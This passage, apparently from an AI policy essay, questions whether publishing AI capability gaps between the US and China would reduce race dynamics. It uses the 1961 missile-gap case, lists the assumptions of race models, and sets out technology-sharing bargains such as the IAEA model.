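The missile case fits less well than the table suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have corrected the American mistake about Soviet missiles and prevented the race. But the United States kept building after the mistake came to light in 1961. It had 40 intercontinental missiles that year, compared with the Soviet Union's four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Earlier decisions may explain some of that growth, but accurate information clearly didn't stop it.

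Several assumptions matter for AI:

- **Fixed capability.** States cannot respond to bad news by spending more, as the United States did after Sputnik.
- **A shared disaster.** An accident hurts every state equally. A state that expected to suffer less than its rival would have less reason to be careful.
- **One risky developer.** Only the winner can cause a disaster in the basic model. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state invests less in safety, because its own caution protects it less.
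- **Perfect information.** Public capabilities are accurate and everyone knows them. Real governments see selected test scores, and they can bluff, spy or keep their best models secret.
- **Agreement about decisiveness.** Every state knows how much a lead is worth. In reality, a government might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is nearly over.

Bitter rivals may also react badly to learning that the gap is wide. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, finds in its model that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Patell and Guest warn that governments afraid of American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

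The gap between publicly released American and Chinese AI models is now narrow. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. If the race is also decisive and the two countries are hostile enough, publishing such scores could encourage both to cut safety. But the scores don't cover models that companies have withheld, so the real gap may be wider, and nobody has a good estimate of how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about language models could make the race look more urgent than it was, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Forecasts like those have mostly proved too slow, so they now offer less reassurance.

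The objection applies mainly to measures that reveal who is ahead, such as published capability tests. A glossary or a method for containing models reveals much less. Sharing technology can even help prevent a race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one risky technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and under some conditions both do better by keeping the bargain. To make such a deal on AI, the United States would have to give China something valuable, but its current chip controls are meant to keep valuable technology from China.
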